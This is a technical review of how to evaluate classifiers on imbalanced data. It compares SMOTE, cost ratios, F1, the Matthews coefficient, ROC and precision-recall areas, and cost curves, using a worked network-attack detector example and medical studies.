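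SMOTE also makes the predicted probabilities of more flexible models less accurate. *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction* measures the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies in a group of patients of whom about 11% had the disease. SMOTE raised this gap from 1.8 to 17.9 percentage points for logistic regression and from 3.0 to 12.9 for XGBoost. With SMOTE, logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.130 and XGBoost 0.112. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Giving every patient the same 11% probability would have scored about 0.10, so both models gave worse probabilities than this constant guess.

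Recalibration can undo much of this damage. In *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, a study of stroke patients, logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.122 without SMOTE and 0.180 with it. Recalibrating the SMOTE model brought its score to 0.123, about the same as without SMOTE, but required outcome data from the second hospital.

Some of the enthusiasm for oversampling may come from a mistake in testing. If researchers apply SMOTE before they split the data, artificial cases in the training set can be near-copies of cases in the test set. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* demonstrates this with random data, on which no model can do better than chance. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.5, which is chance level, with SMOTE applied only to the training cases, but the models seemed to perform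 much better with SMOTE applied before the split.

### A trial that could settle the question

Autor and colleagues adjusted weighted and unweighted models for costs in the same way, but on data with ten or more classes. Musayev tuned the thresholds of both kinds of model, but to maximize F1 and mostly on synthetic data. A better trial would use real two-class data and fix several cost ratios in advance, such as 10, 100 and 1,000. It would train three versions of each model, one as usual, one with weights equal to the cost ratio and one with SMOTE. It would then recalibrate every version and tune its threshold by the same method on a separate set of cases, and compare the total cost of each version's errors on new cases.

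In theory, if weighting improves learning at all, it should do so in models too simple to fit the true probabilities and in networks that stop training early. The trial should therefore include both linear and flexible models and vary how long the networks train. If weighting did not help in those cases, there would be little reason to use it with a model that gives probabilities.

The test data would also need far more positives than most public datasets contain. Detector B misses 10% of attacks. Suppose a missed attack costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. With 100 attacks in the test set, the number of misses would typically vary by about 3 in either direction by chance, which would change B's total cost by 15%. That is more than twice the largest gain in utility that Autor and colleagues found. With 10,000 attacks, the variation in cost would be about 1.5%. Testing both versions on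 the same attacks would reduce the variation further, because some attacks are hard for any model to catch.

*Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models* is the protocol for a review that will pool clinical studies from 2009 to 2024 in which the rare outcome affects fewer than 30% of patients. The reviewers plan to compare resampling and cost-sensitive training with no correction, and to examine whether the results depend on model type, sample size and degree of imbalance. The pooled figures for the area under the ROC curve should be informative, because the threshold does not affect that measure. Sensitivity and specificity will be harder to interpret in studies where the uncorrected model kept a threshold of 0.5.

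## Scoring a detector when its threshold is fixed

UnderBagging ranked first by one measure and 28th by another in Liu and Luo's benchmark. Once a detector's threshold is fixed, every measure is computed from the same four counts, so rankings differ because the measures assign different costs to a missed attack and a false alarm. In *A study on cost behaviors of binary classification measures in class-imbalanced problems*, Hu and Dong (2014) argue that any classification measure implies such costs, even when nobody has specified them.

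### Three detectors and six measures

A third detector, C, is B with a higher threshold, so it catches only 70 of the 100 attacks but raises only 100 false alarms.

Accuracy, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) and total cost (ρ · FN + FP) need no new formulas. With P positives and N negatives, the other three measures are:

weighted accuracy = (ρ · TP + TN) / (ρ · P + N)

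F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

Matthews coefficient = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP) · (TN + FN) · P · N].

Weighted accuracy is ordinary accuracy with each attack counted ρ times. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is closer to the lower of the two. The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the predicted and true labels. It runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing gives about 0.

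| Measure | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9990 | 0.9899 | 0.9987 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.500 | 0.945 | 0.849 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.151 | 0.519 |
| Matthews coefficient | undefined | 0.271 | 0.536 |
| Weighted accuracy, ρ = 100 | 0.909 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Total cost, ρ = 100 | 10,000 | 1,999 | 3,100 |

Detector A's Matthews coefficient is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero, though some software reports 0. Each of the three detectors ranks first on at least one measure.

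### Why B looks excellent and poor at once

B has a balanced accuracy of 0.945 and an F1 of 0.151. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall on each class, and B's recall is high on both. F1 also depends on precision, which is low because more than nine in ten of B's alarms are false.

A formula from Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, connects the two views. If β is the share of events that a detector flags, then

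Matthews coefficient = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) · √[π(1 − π) / (β(1 − β))].

For B, the first factor is 0.89, close to a perfect 1. The second is only 0.305, because B flags about 1.1% of events when only 0.1% are attacks. If half the traffic were attacks, the second factor would be about 1, and B would have a Matthews coefficient of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.94, with the same balanced accuracy.

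*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) works through a similar case with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. As prevalence falls from 50% to 0.1%, F1 falls from 0.842 to 0.016 and the Matthews coefficient from 0.704 to 0.074, while balanced accuracy stays at 0.85.

Both of B's results are correct, but neither includes ρ, so they don't show whether B is worth running. B costs less than never raising an alarm if ρ is above 11.1.

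### The costs inside balanced accuracy

Accuracy implies a cost ratio of 1, while balanced accuracy implies a ratio of (1 − π)/π. Here that ratio is 999, the same as the one implied by balancing the training data.

Hu and Dong call a measure "proper" for imbalanced data if it penalizes an error on the rare class more than an error on the common one. Balanced accuracy meets this criterion, but accuracy does not. However, the criterion assumes that missing the rare class is the worse error, and it doesn't account for how much worse.

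One of their own examples shows why the amount matters. The two classes follow overlapping normal distributions, and one case in 1,000 is positive. The threshold with the best balanced accuracy misses 16% of the positives and flags 16% of the negatives. The threshold with the best F1, a measure they call "improper", misses 87% of the positives and flags 0.09% of the negatives. For 100,000 events at ρ = 100, the first threshold costs about 17,400 and the second about 8,800. Never raising an alarm costs 10,000, so the threshold chosen with the "proper" measure, balanced accuracy, is worse than having no detector. It is better than the F1 threshold only when ρ is above about 222.

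It is tempting to fix balanced accuracy by weighting sensitivity and specificity by the costs. At ρ = 100, that means a weight of 100/101 on sensitivity and 1/101 on specificity. B then scores 0.901, but a detector that flags everything scores 0.990, although it costs 50 times as much. The mistake is to count rarity twice. Sensitivity already divides by the small number of attacks, so these weights imply a cost ratio of 100 × 999, or 99,900. For a true ratio of 100, the weight on sensitivity should be only

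ρ · P / (ρ · P + N) = 10,000 / 109,900 = 9.1%.

With that weight, B's weighted sum is 0.982, the same as its weighted accuracy. Sources define "weighted accuracy" differently. *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) uses it for any weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, while Lombardo and colleagues use it for the version that weights the cases.

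### The costs inside F1

F1 does not correspond to a fixed cost ratio between false alarms and misses. Its denominator, 2 · TP + FP + FN, equals the number of alarms plus the number of positives. Suppose a detector flags one more event, which has probability p of being an attack. On average, the numerator rises by 2p and the denominator by 1, so F1 rises only if 2p is greater than the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half the highest F1 the detector can achieve, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*.

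Setting F1/2 equal to the cost threshold 1/(1 + ρ) gives the implied ratio:

ρ = 2/F1 − 1.

The same ratio applies when comparing two detectors. For B it is 12.2, and another detector has a higher F1 than B exactly when it has a lower total cost at ρ = 12.2. C meets this condition, with a total cost of 466 against B's 1,121. For C the implied ratio is 2.9. As a detector improves, F1 and the ratio both approach 1, so the better the detector is, the less a missed attack counts relative to a false alarm. This is odd, since the harm an attack does doesn't depend on the quality of the detector.

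Hu and Dong instead conclude that F1 gives both errors the same cost, because they rewrite maximising F1 as minimising (FP + FN)/TP and read the costs from the numerator alone. Each extra miss also lowers TP, and including that effect again makes the cost of a miss 2/F1 − 1 times that of a false positive.

Lipton and colleagues point out that, because the threshold moves, the decision about one event depends on the others in the same batch. An event with a 10% chance of being positive gets an alarm if it is the most likely positive in its batch. In a large batch where every other event has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the same event gets no alarm. With fixed costs, the other events would not affect the decision.

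If a model has learned nothing and gives every event the same probability, it gets its best F1 by flagging everything, however rare the positives are. In the network example, flagging everything instead of nothing raises F1 from 0 to 0.002 and, at ρ = 100, raises the cost from 10,000 to 99,900. Lipton and colleagues worried about this in software that tags medical articles with 26,853 possible subject labels. If the model has no useful information about a rare label, maximising the average F1 over labels makes it attach that label to articles often.

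With a model that has learned something, the usual danger is that maximizing F1 sets the threshold too high. If B's scores follow normal distributions of equal width, its best F1 is about 0.61, with the threshold at a probability of about 31%. At that threshold, B would catch 55 attacks, raise 24 false alarms and cost about 4,550 at ρ = 100, more than twice as much as at its existing threshold.

Baygin and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data with a prevalence of 10% and ρ = 20. They chose thresholds on 2,000 cases and tested them on another 2,000:

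| Rule for choosing the threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 | 78% | 96.3% | 0.738 | 473.5 |
| Default of 0.5 | 82% | 94.0% | 0.695 | 414.0 |
| Best balanced accuracy | 89% | 90.2% | 0.643 | 308.0 |
| Lowest cost | 92% | 86.7% | 0.591 | 279.5 |
| Sensitivity of at least 95% | 95% | 80.7% | 0.515 | 274.0 |

The threshold with the highest F1 also has the highest cost. It implies a cost ratio of 1.7, while balanced accuracy implies 9, which is closer to the true ratio of 20. The last rule slightly beat the lowest-cost rule on the test cases, which can easily happen when a team picks a threshold on one sample and applies it to another.

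A common remedy is F2, which gives more weight to sensitivity. It implies that a missed case is 5/F2 − 1 times as bad as a false alarm. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) recommend F2 for a breast-cancer classifier because they think F1 partly hides the missed cancers. The classifier's average F1 was 0.953 and its average F2 was 0.950. At these scores, a missed cancer counts as about 1.1 times as bad as a false alarm under F1 and 4.3 times as bad under F2. F2 is an improvement, but few doctors would choose a ratio of 4.3.

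### Weighted accuracy ranks detectors by cost

A team that can name a cost ratio has a simpler option. Replacing TP with P − FN and TN with N − FP in the formula for weighted accuracy gives

weighted accuracy = 1 − (ρ · FN + FP) / (ρ · P + N).

The fraction is the total cost divided by the cost of getting every case wrong. The denominator is the same for every detector on a given test set, so the detector with the highest weighted accuracy always has the lowest total cost. Lombardo and colleagues prove this for when costs are the same for all cases in a class and an error costs more than a correct prediction.

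Weighted accuracy ranks detectors the same way as total cost, so its advantage is mainly convenience. It lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't grow with the size of the test set. It can still make a useless detector look good. At ρ = 100, A has a weighted accuracy of 0.909, and B's 0.982 looks only slightly better, even though B's total cost is 80% lower. Like ordinary accuracy, weighted accuracy means little without the better trivial classifier's score for comparison.

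### When the test set has the wrong prevalence

Teams often test detectors on data with far more positives than they will meet in use. Sensitivity and specificity carry over if each class looks the same in both places, but the other measures need a correction. For weighted accuracy, Lombardo and colleagues adjust the weight on positives. In terms of the cost ratio, the correction is

corrected ρ = ρ · (odds of a positive in use) / (odds of a positive in the test set).

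Suppose that a team tests B on 100 attacks and 100 ordinary events, where it catches 90 attacks and raises one false alarm. In use, the odds of an attack are 1 to 999, so a cost ratio of 100 becomes 0.1001. Each attack in the test set should count for about a tenth of an ordinary event, which seems backwards until one remembers how many ordinary events each of the 100 represents. The weighted accuracy is then

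(0.1001 × 90 + 99) / (0.1001 × 100 + 100) = 0.982,

as it was on the full traffic. Without the correction it would be 0.901, and flagging everything would score 0.990. These are the figures from the weighted sum with the wrong weights, because balancing the test set and then applying the costs also counts rarity twice.

If the corrected ratio is 1, no weights are needed, because plain accuracy already ranks detectors by their cost in use. At ρ = 100, a corrected ratio of 1 requires 999 ordinary events for every 100 attacks, the same mix that Elkan's theorem gives for training data.

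F1 and the Matthews coefficient need a similar correction, which recalculates the four confusion-matrix counts from sensitivity, specificity and the prevalence where the detector is used. This lowers B's F1 from 0.942 on the balanced test set to 0.151.

No formula can make up for a small number of negatives. With 100 ordinary events in the test set, each false alarm changes specificity by one percentage point, which corresponds to 999 false alarms per 100,000 events in use. If B had happened to raise none in the test, the corrected result would have included no false alarms either.

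### When costs vary from case to case

The proof assumes that every missed positive costs the same, which is wrong for card fraud and many other uses. Lombardo and colleagues therefore ran simulations with varying costs. One set used telephone customers who might cancel their contracts, where a miss costs more if the customer pays more. The other used borrowers who might default. The researchers tried the full range of prevalences and cost ratios with samples of 200 cases. For each sample, they flagged 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 200 cases at random, then ranked the results by each measure and by actual cost.

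Weighted accuracy, calculated from average costs, agreed closely with the actual cost in almost every setting. Balanced accuracy and the Matthews coefficient agreed with it only when ρ was close to the number of negatives per positive. F1 did well when ρ was above that number and tended to rank the results in the wrong order when ρ was below it.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the simulated detectors flagged cases at random. Each extra random flag lowers the expected cost only if ρ exceeds the number of negatives per positive, while F1 rises on average with every extra flag. The simulations therefore mostly test whether a measure rewards random flags exactly when they lower the expected cost. They don't test how well the measure ranks detectors that have learned something, such as B and C.

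A second test measured how much money a team would lose by using each measure to select a model. It set each model's sensitivity to the square of its false-alarm rate, so a model that flagged half of the negatives caught only a quarter of the positives. None of the candidate models was better than guessing, so we can learn little from this test about choosing between useful models.

The simulations are more helpful for judging when average costs stop working. Weighted accuracy became unreliable when 2% or fewer of the customers brought in about 60% or more of the revenue. It stayed reliable when the big customers' share of revenue was below about 40%, or when they made up at least 5% of all customers. If a few cases account for most of the cost, no measure based on the four counts can show whether the detector gets those cases right, so the team has to add up the costs case by case.

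### The case for the Matthews coefficient

Chicco and Jurman argue in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (2020) that accuracy and F1 can be too optimistic on imbalanced data, whereas the Matthews coefficient is high only if a detector does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023), they propose the coefficient as the standard measure for binary classification.

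The 2021 paper with Tötsch makes the argument most clearly, using four rates: sensitivity, specificity, precision, and the share of unflagged cases that are negative. High accuracy or F1 guarantees that two of these are high, and high balanced accuracy guarantees three. Only a high Matthews coefficient guarantees all four. When positives are rare, precision is the rate that high balanced accuracy doesn't guarantee.

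One criticism of F1 is that it ignores true negatives. Baygin and colleagues fix the other three counts at 90 caught positives, 10 misses and 10 false alarms. F1 is 0.9 with either 0 or 10,000 true negatives, while the Matthews coefficient rises from −0.1 to 0.899. F1 also depends on which class is called positive. On another of their confusion matrices, swapping which class is positive changes F1 from 0.727 to 0.984 but leaves the Matthews coefficient at 0.715.

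The second point is a good reason to state the positive class whenever one reports F1. The first is less serious for a detector of rare events, because total cost doesn't depend on true negatives either, given the number of misses and false alarms, and with 99,900 ordinary events there are always some true negatives.

A high Matthews coefficient is reassuring, but a low one is hard to interpret. Chicco and colleagues describe a detector much like B that catches 100 of 101 positives and raises 5,000 false alarms among 99,900 negatives. Its balanced accuracy is 0.97 and its Matthews coefficient is 0.136. They take the low coefficient as a warning that predictions and true classes hardly correlate at this prevalence, but add that the detector is far better than guessing and could still help doctors identify people who are almost certainly healthy. At ρ = 100, its total cost would be about half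 that of raising no alarms.

They also accept that the Matthews coefficient isn't suitable for comparing results from different datasets. A classifier with 70% sensitivity and specificity has a coefficient of 0.4 on balanced data, but one with 80% for both has only 0.3 when 5% of cases are positive. Surveys weigh these points differently. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) calls balanced accuracy unsuitable under extreme imbalance and the Matthews coefficient reliable. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) lists the coefficient's dependence on prevalence as a drawback and comparability across datasets as a strength of balanced accuracy.

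Like F1, the Matthews coefficient implies a cost ratio that changes with the detector. When positives are rare, it nearly equals the square root of the product of precision and sensitivity. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) shows that the probability threshold that maximizes this product is half the precision at that threshold. The implied ratio is therefore about 2/precision − 1, which is 23 for B and 3.9 for C. This explains why the coefficient ranks C above B even though B costs less at ρ = 100. Chicco and colleagues recommend the coefficient to people who care equally about both classes and about all four rates, which excludes anyone who thinks a missed attack is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

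### When nobody knows the costs

The best argument for F1 and the Matthews coefficient is that there may be no single cost ratio to apply. Piérard and colleagues note that the organiser of a public competition doesn't know what readers will use the ranked methods for. F1 at least responds to both misses and false alarms. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, consider it well suited to a rare positive class because it concentrates on that class. They add that anomaly detection researchers generally avoid balanced measures, which ignore how common anomalies are in use.

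But F1 is not a neutral compromise between precision and sensitivity. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) finds that the ranking by F1 can lie anywhere between the rankings by the two, depending on which detectors are compared. When positives are rare and false alarms are common, differences in precision tend to affect the F1 ranking more than differences in sensitivity do.

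F1 is also hard to compare between benchmarks. In those that Hermary and colleagues examined, the share of anomalies ranged from 0.19% in a collection of time series to 90% in an image test that treats nine classes out of ten as abnormal. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.004 on the first and 0.947 on the second, so an F1 of 0.9 would be remarkable on the first but lower than the score from flagging everything on the second. The Matthews coefficient can also be reported on different scales. Hermary and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1, which would turn B's 0.271 into 0.636.

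A rough cost ratio may be easier to obtain than defenders of F1 suppose. Lombardo and colleagues propose asking people to rank a few imaginary detectors. Suppose 5% of cases are positive. A team might agree that flagging everything is worse than getting 60% of each class wrong, and that flagging nothing is worse than catching every positive while wrongly flagging 60% of the negatives. Those two judgements put the cost ratio, ρ, between 11.4 and 12.7. That range is narrower than the judgements justify, since using 50% instead of 60% widens it to between 9.5 and 19. Even the wider range rules out the ratio of about 1 that a high F1 implies.

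A competition organiser can also avoid choosing a ratio by publishing the four counts for every entry, so that readers can work out the total cost at any ρ. Chicco and colleagues point out that no single measure is as informative as the full confusion matrix.

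## Comparing detectors when costs or thresholds are not settled

B and C differ only in their threshold. If nobody has chosen between them yet, a comparison with another detector has to cover every threshold a user might pick. Researchers plot performance across these thresholds as a curve and usually summarize it by the area underneath. They disagree about which curve to use when positives are rare.

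### Two curves from one ranked list

Suppose a detector scores ten events, three of them attacks, and the attacks come first, third and sixth in order of suspicion. Lowering the threshold one event at a time gives these rates:

| Events flagged | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (attack) | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 14% | 50% |
| 3 (attack) | 67% | 14% | 67% |
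| 4 | 67% | 29% | 50% |
| 5 | 67% | 43% | 40% |
| 6 (attack) | 100% | 43% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 30% |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the second column against the third. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen attack ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary event. Here the attack ranks higher in 17 of the 21 possible pairs, so the area is 0.810. The precision-recall curve plots the last column against sensitivity. Its area is roughly the average precision at the ranks where attacks occur, (1 + 2/3 + 1/2)/3, or 0.722. A random ranking has an expected ROC area of 0.5 at any prevalence, while its precision-recall area is about equal to the prevalence.

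Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, prove that a detector's ROC and precision-recall curves represent the same confusion matrices. If one detector's ROC curve is never below a rival's, its precision-recall curve isn't either. The areas under the two types of curve can therefore disagree about which detector is better only when the detectors' curves cross.

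Davis and Goadrich also warn against joining distant precision-recall points with straight lines, because precision does not change linearly with sensitivity. In their extreme example, the correct area under the curve is 0.031, but straight lines give 0.50. The warning still matters, because *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* tested ten tools used in more than 3,000 published studies and found that they ranked classifiers differently.

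### The complaint about the ROC area

If B's scores follow normal distributions of equal width, its ROC area is about 0.995, which looks nearly perfect, but its precision-recall area is only about 0.64. The ROC curve divides false alarms by the 99,900 ordinary events, so B's 999 false alarms count as a rate of only 1%. Liu and colleagues call the ROC area deceptive under severe imbalance for this reason.

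Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives in which the ranking of two detectors by ROC area is the reverse of their ranking by precision-recall area. The first detector has the higher ROC area, 0.875 against 0.813, but its precision-recall area is only 0.038, against 0.514 for the second. The second detector puts more than half of the positives near the top of its list.

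Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, compare two simulated detectors that both have an ROC area of 0.8. The "good early retrieval" detector ranks some positives very high but scatters the rest down the list. The "poor early retrieval" detector rarely ranks a positive very low but mixes many negatives with the positives at the top. When the second detector catches 500 of 1,000 positives, it raises 160 false alarms if there are 1,000 negatives and 1,600 if there are 10,000. Its precision falls from about 75% to 25%, but its ROC curve stays the same. Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer the precision-recall plot because it shows this fall and ranks the "good early retrieval" detector first.

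Whether the early detector is really better depends on the cost ratio. From the score distributions in the simulation, one can work out the lowest expected cost each detector can reach with 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives:

| Cost ratio ρ | Better trivial classifier | Good early retrieval | Poor early retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 781 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 5,275 | 5,275 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 7,807 |

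The early detector is the better choice when ρ is below the number of negatives per positive, which is 10 here. Above 10 the other detector is better, and at ρ = 100 the early detector can do no better than flagging everything. The ROC area doesn't distinguish the two detectors, and the precision-recall area is higher for the worse one when misses are costly enough.

Saito and Rehmsmeier also re-tested five programs that search for microRNA genes, on a set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest ROC area, 0.886, but a precision-recall area of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower ROC area, 0.772, but a higher precision-recall area, 0.106. All five programs had precision-recall areas below 0.11, so a biologist who followed up their predictions would mostly find false alarms, which a reader wouldn't guess from an ROC area of 0.886. Yet of 33 genome studies with large imbalanced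 datasets that Saito and Rehmsmeier reviewed, 22 used ROC analysis and only four used precision-recall curves.

### Which ranking mistakes each area counts

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the idea that the precision-recall area is generally better for rare positives. They start by writing both areas as averages over thresholds placed at each positive's score:

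ROC area = 1 − average of (false-alarm rate)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) · average of (false-alarm rate / share of events flagged).

The only difference that depends on the model is the division by the share of events flagged. That share is tiny near the top of the list, so a false alarm there counts heavily.

They then define a mistake as an attack ranked directly below an ordinary event, and ask how much each area gains when the two swap places. The ten-event list has two such mistakes:

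| Mistake corrected | ROC area | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 0.722 |
| Ranks 2 and 3 | 0.857 | 0.833 |
| Ranks 5 and 6 | 0.857 | 0.756 |

Either correction puts one more of the 21 positive-negative pairs in the right order, so both raise the ROC area by the same amount. The correction nearer the top of the ranking raises the precision-recall area more than three times as much as the other does.

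McDermott and colleagues state the second result as a theorem for any list, but it needs a condition. Moving an attack up one place from rank k raises average precision by the precision at rank k, divided by k − 1 and by the number of attacks. This gain is guaranteed to shrink further down the list only if precision falls too. In a list with nine ordinary events, then nine attacks, then one ordinary event and one attack, correcting the lower mistake raises average precision more than twice as much as correcting the upper one. A detector worth using rarely produces such a list, so the theorem is a good guide in practice.

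McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the ROC area and the precision-recall area should depend on what the model is for, not on class imbalance. They recommend the ROC area when nobody knows how the model will be used, because there is then no reason to prefer one correction to another. They also recommend it when misses do serious harm, as in cancer screening, because the threshold will then be low and mistakes among the highest scores won't change who gets missed. The precision-recall area suits cases where false alarms are expensive, such as choosing a few molecules for laboratory tests.

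The advice about expensive misses is too strong when positives are very rare. In the network example at ρ = 100, the effective imbalance is still about 10:1, and with normally distributed scores the best threshold flags fewer than 1% of events. A mistake at rank 50,000 affects the ROC area as much as one at rank 800, but it can't affect any decision the team will make. The lower part of the list matters only when misses are costly relative to the imbalance, as the two simulated detectors show.

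### The fairness experiments

A third theorem concerns data with two groups of people, one with far fewer positives. If the model's probabilities are calibrated for the group with fewer positives and that group's prevalence is low enough, the correction that most improves the area under the precision-recall curve will almost certainly be within the other group.

McDermott and colleagues simulated this with two groups, whose prevalences were 5% and 1%, and an initial ROC area of 0.85. They corrected 50 ranking mistakes one at a time, always choosing the correction that most increased ROC area, then did the same for precision-recall area. Choosing by ROC area improved both groups about equally, while choosing by precision-recall area mostly improved the group with more positives. In a more realistic version, they tried 15 slight random shuffles of the ranking, kept the best result, and repeated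 this 25 times. Choosing by precision-recall area then worsened the ranking within the 1% group. However, each group had only 100 cases in that version, so the 1% group would have had about one positive.

They also trained XGBoost models on four public datasets, covering income, reoffending, law students and hospital patients, and compared groups by sex and by race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. The greater the difference in prevalence, the more the precision-recall area favored the group with more positives (a rank correlation of 0.905 over eight comparisons). The effect was mild, and the differences in prevalence were well below the simulation's fivefold difference.

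A search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that called the area under the precision-recall curve better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The usual citation was Davis and Goadrich, who recommend the curve for skewed data but never say that its area is better for choosing a model.

### What others have made of the argument

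Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, also see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". In their view, the ROC area measures how well a model separates the classes and was never meant to measure cost or usefulness. They object that the precision-recall area has no clear interpretation, varies with prevalence and ignores true negatives. The last objection is weak for rare events. On a fixed test set, precision and sensitivity determine the number of true negatives whenever the detector catches at least one positive.

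Other recent work still favors the precision-recall area. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compares methods for predicting missing connections in a network, using test sets with ten negatives per positive. The two areas ranked the methods quite differently on many of the networks, and the paper recommends the precision-recall area. Disagreement alone doesn't show which ranking is right, but people who use such predictions often look only at the top of the list, which this area emphasizes.

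*Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* (Ventura, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 17,018 Brazilian Covid patients to argue against relying on the ROC area alone. Its model for predicting which patients would need dialysis had an ROC area of 0.928, but at a threshold of 0.5 it found only 37% of those patients, with a precision of 54%. A high ROC area therefore doesn't prove that a model is useful. But the low sensitivity comes largely from the threshold, and 0.5 makes sense only if missing a patient is no worse than a false alarm. Rebalancing the training data raised sensitivity, lowered precision and barely changed the ROC area, as one would expect if rebalancing mainly moved the threshold.

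Jaspers and colleagues, who ran the RARE25 challenge, agree with McDermott and colleagues that neither area is always preferable.

### Precision-recall areas from different datasets

If each ordinary event in the ten-event list became ten events with the same score, the ROC area would still be 0.810, but average precision would fall from 0.722 to 0.419. Average precision therefore can't be compared between datasets unless they have the same prevalence.

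*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (Altman, 2026) reports both average precision and ROC area for a model that detects a rare heart condition from electrocardiograms. The data came from a German collection, where 0.32% of recordings showed the condition, and a Chinese one, where 0.16% did. A model trained on the German recordings had an average precision of 0.693 on German data and 0.445 on Chinese data, while its ROC area fell only from 0.994 to 0.963.

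Altman attributes part of the fall to the lower prevalence and points out that lift, which is average precision divided by prevalence, rose from 216 to 278. But the maximum possible lift rises as prevalence falls. A perfect detector has a lift of about 311 on the German data and 627 on the Chinese, so a higher lift doesn't mean a better ranking. As a rough check, halving the prevalence halves the odds that an alarm is correct, which would lower a precision of 69% to 53%. The fall in average precision to 0.445 therefore probably includes some real loss, which the lower ROC area also suggests. A fair comparison would recalculate precision at each threshold for a common prevalence.

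The final system, tested once on held-out recordings, had an average precision of 0.595 and an ROC area of 0.950. Only 14 of the 6,713 test recordings were positive, and the 95% interval for average precision ran from 0.35 to 0.85.

Hermary and colleagues studied how random scores behave at ratios from 99:1 to 1:99, with 100 runs for each. The average precision-recall area closely followed the share of positives, so a value of 0.90 shows no skill when 90% of test cases are positive. The ROC area stayed at 0.5 on average but varied widely under extreme imbalance. Runs that beat 0.5 did so by up to 0.25 on average, so a useless detector could easily score 0.75. A deviation of 0.25 is exactly what one would expect with a single positive in the test set, because the area then depends entirely on where that case happens to rank. With 100 positives, the area would typically vary by only about 0.03,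 however rare they were. The variation therefore comes from having few positives, and a larger test set with the same share of positives would fix it.

### Cost curves

Drummond and Holte proposed cost curves, which show the cost directly. The horizontal axis combines prevalence and the cost ratio,

x = πρ / (πρ + 1 − π),

and the vertical axis shows the expected cost as a share of the cost of getting every case wrong:

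x · (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − x) · (1 − specificity).

Each threshold becomes a straight line, which starts at its false-alarm rate on the left and ends at its miss rate on the right. The lowest line at any x is the cheapest choice there. For the network example, the lines cross at these points:

| Cost ratio ρ | Position x | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Below 0.0014 | Never alarm |
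| 1.4 to 45 | 0.0014 to 0.043 | Detector C |
| 45 to 9,890 | 0.043 to 0.908 | Detector B |
| Above 9,890 | Above 0.908 | Always alarm |

A team that can't say whether ρ is 100 or 1,000 should still choose B. A team that thinks ρ is between 20 and 80 has a harder choice and needs to determine whether ρ is above 45.

Saito and Rehmsmeier found cost curves less informative because the plots looked the same for balanced and imbalanced data. Imbalance instead changes the x value at which the user should read the plot. In their example, though, they estimated the costs from the class sizes, which gave a cost ratio of about 10 for the imbalanced data and kept x at 0.5. With equal costs, x would have moved from 0.5 to 0.09.

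Van Calster and colleagues recommend a close relative, the decision curve, which plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. Net benefit is (true positives − false positives/ρ) / all cases. They describe a model that helps surgeons decide how extensively to operate on ovarian tumours. Doctors from several countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40%, which correspond to cost ratios ρ from 19 down to 1.5. A model with the highest net benefit over that whole range is the right choice even if the doctors never agree on a threshold.

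### Averaging over unknown costs

The statistician David Hand proposed the H-measure in 2009 to address a different problem with the ROC area. He showed that if users always choose the best threshold for their costs, the ROC area amounts to an average cost over many cost ratios, weighted in a way that depends on the detector's own scores. Comparing two detectors by ROC area would thus assume different likely costs for each, even though the costs don't depend on which detector a team buys. The H-measure uses the same weights for every detector and rescales the result so that a perfect detector gets 1 and a useless one gets 0.

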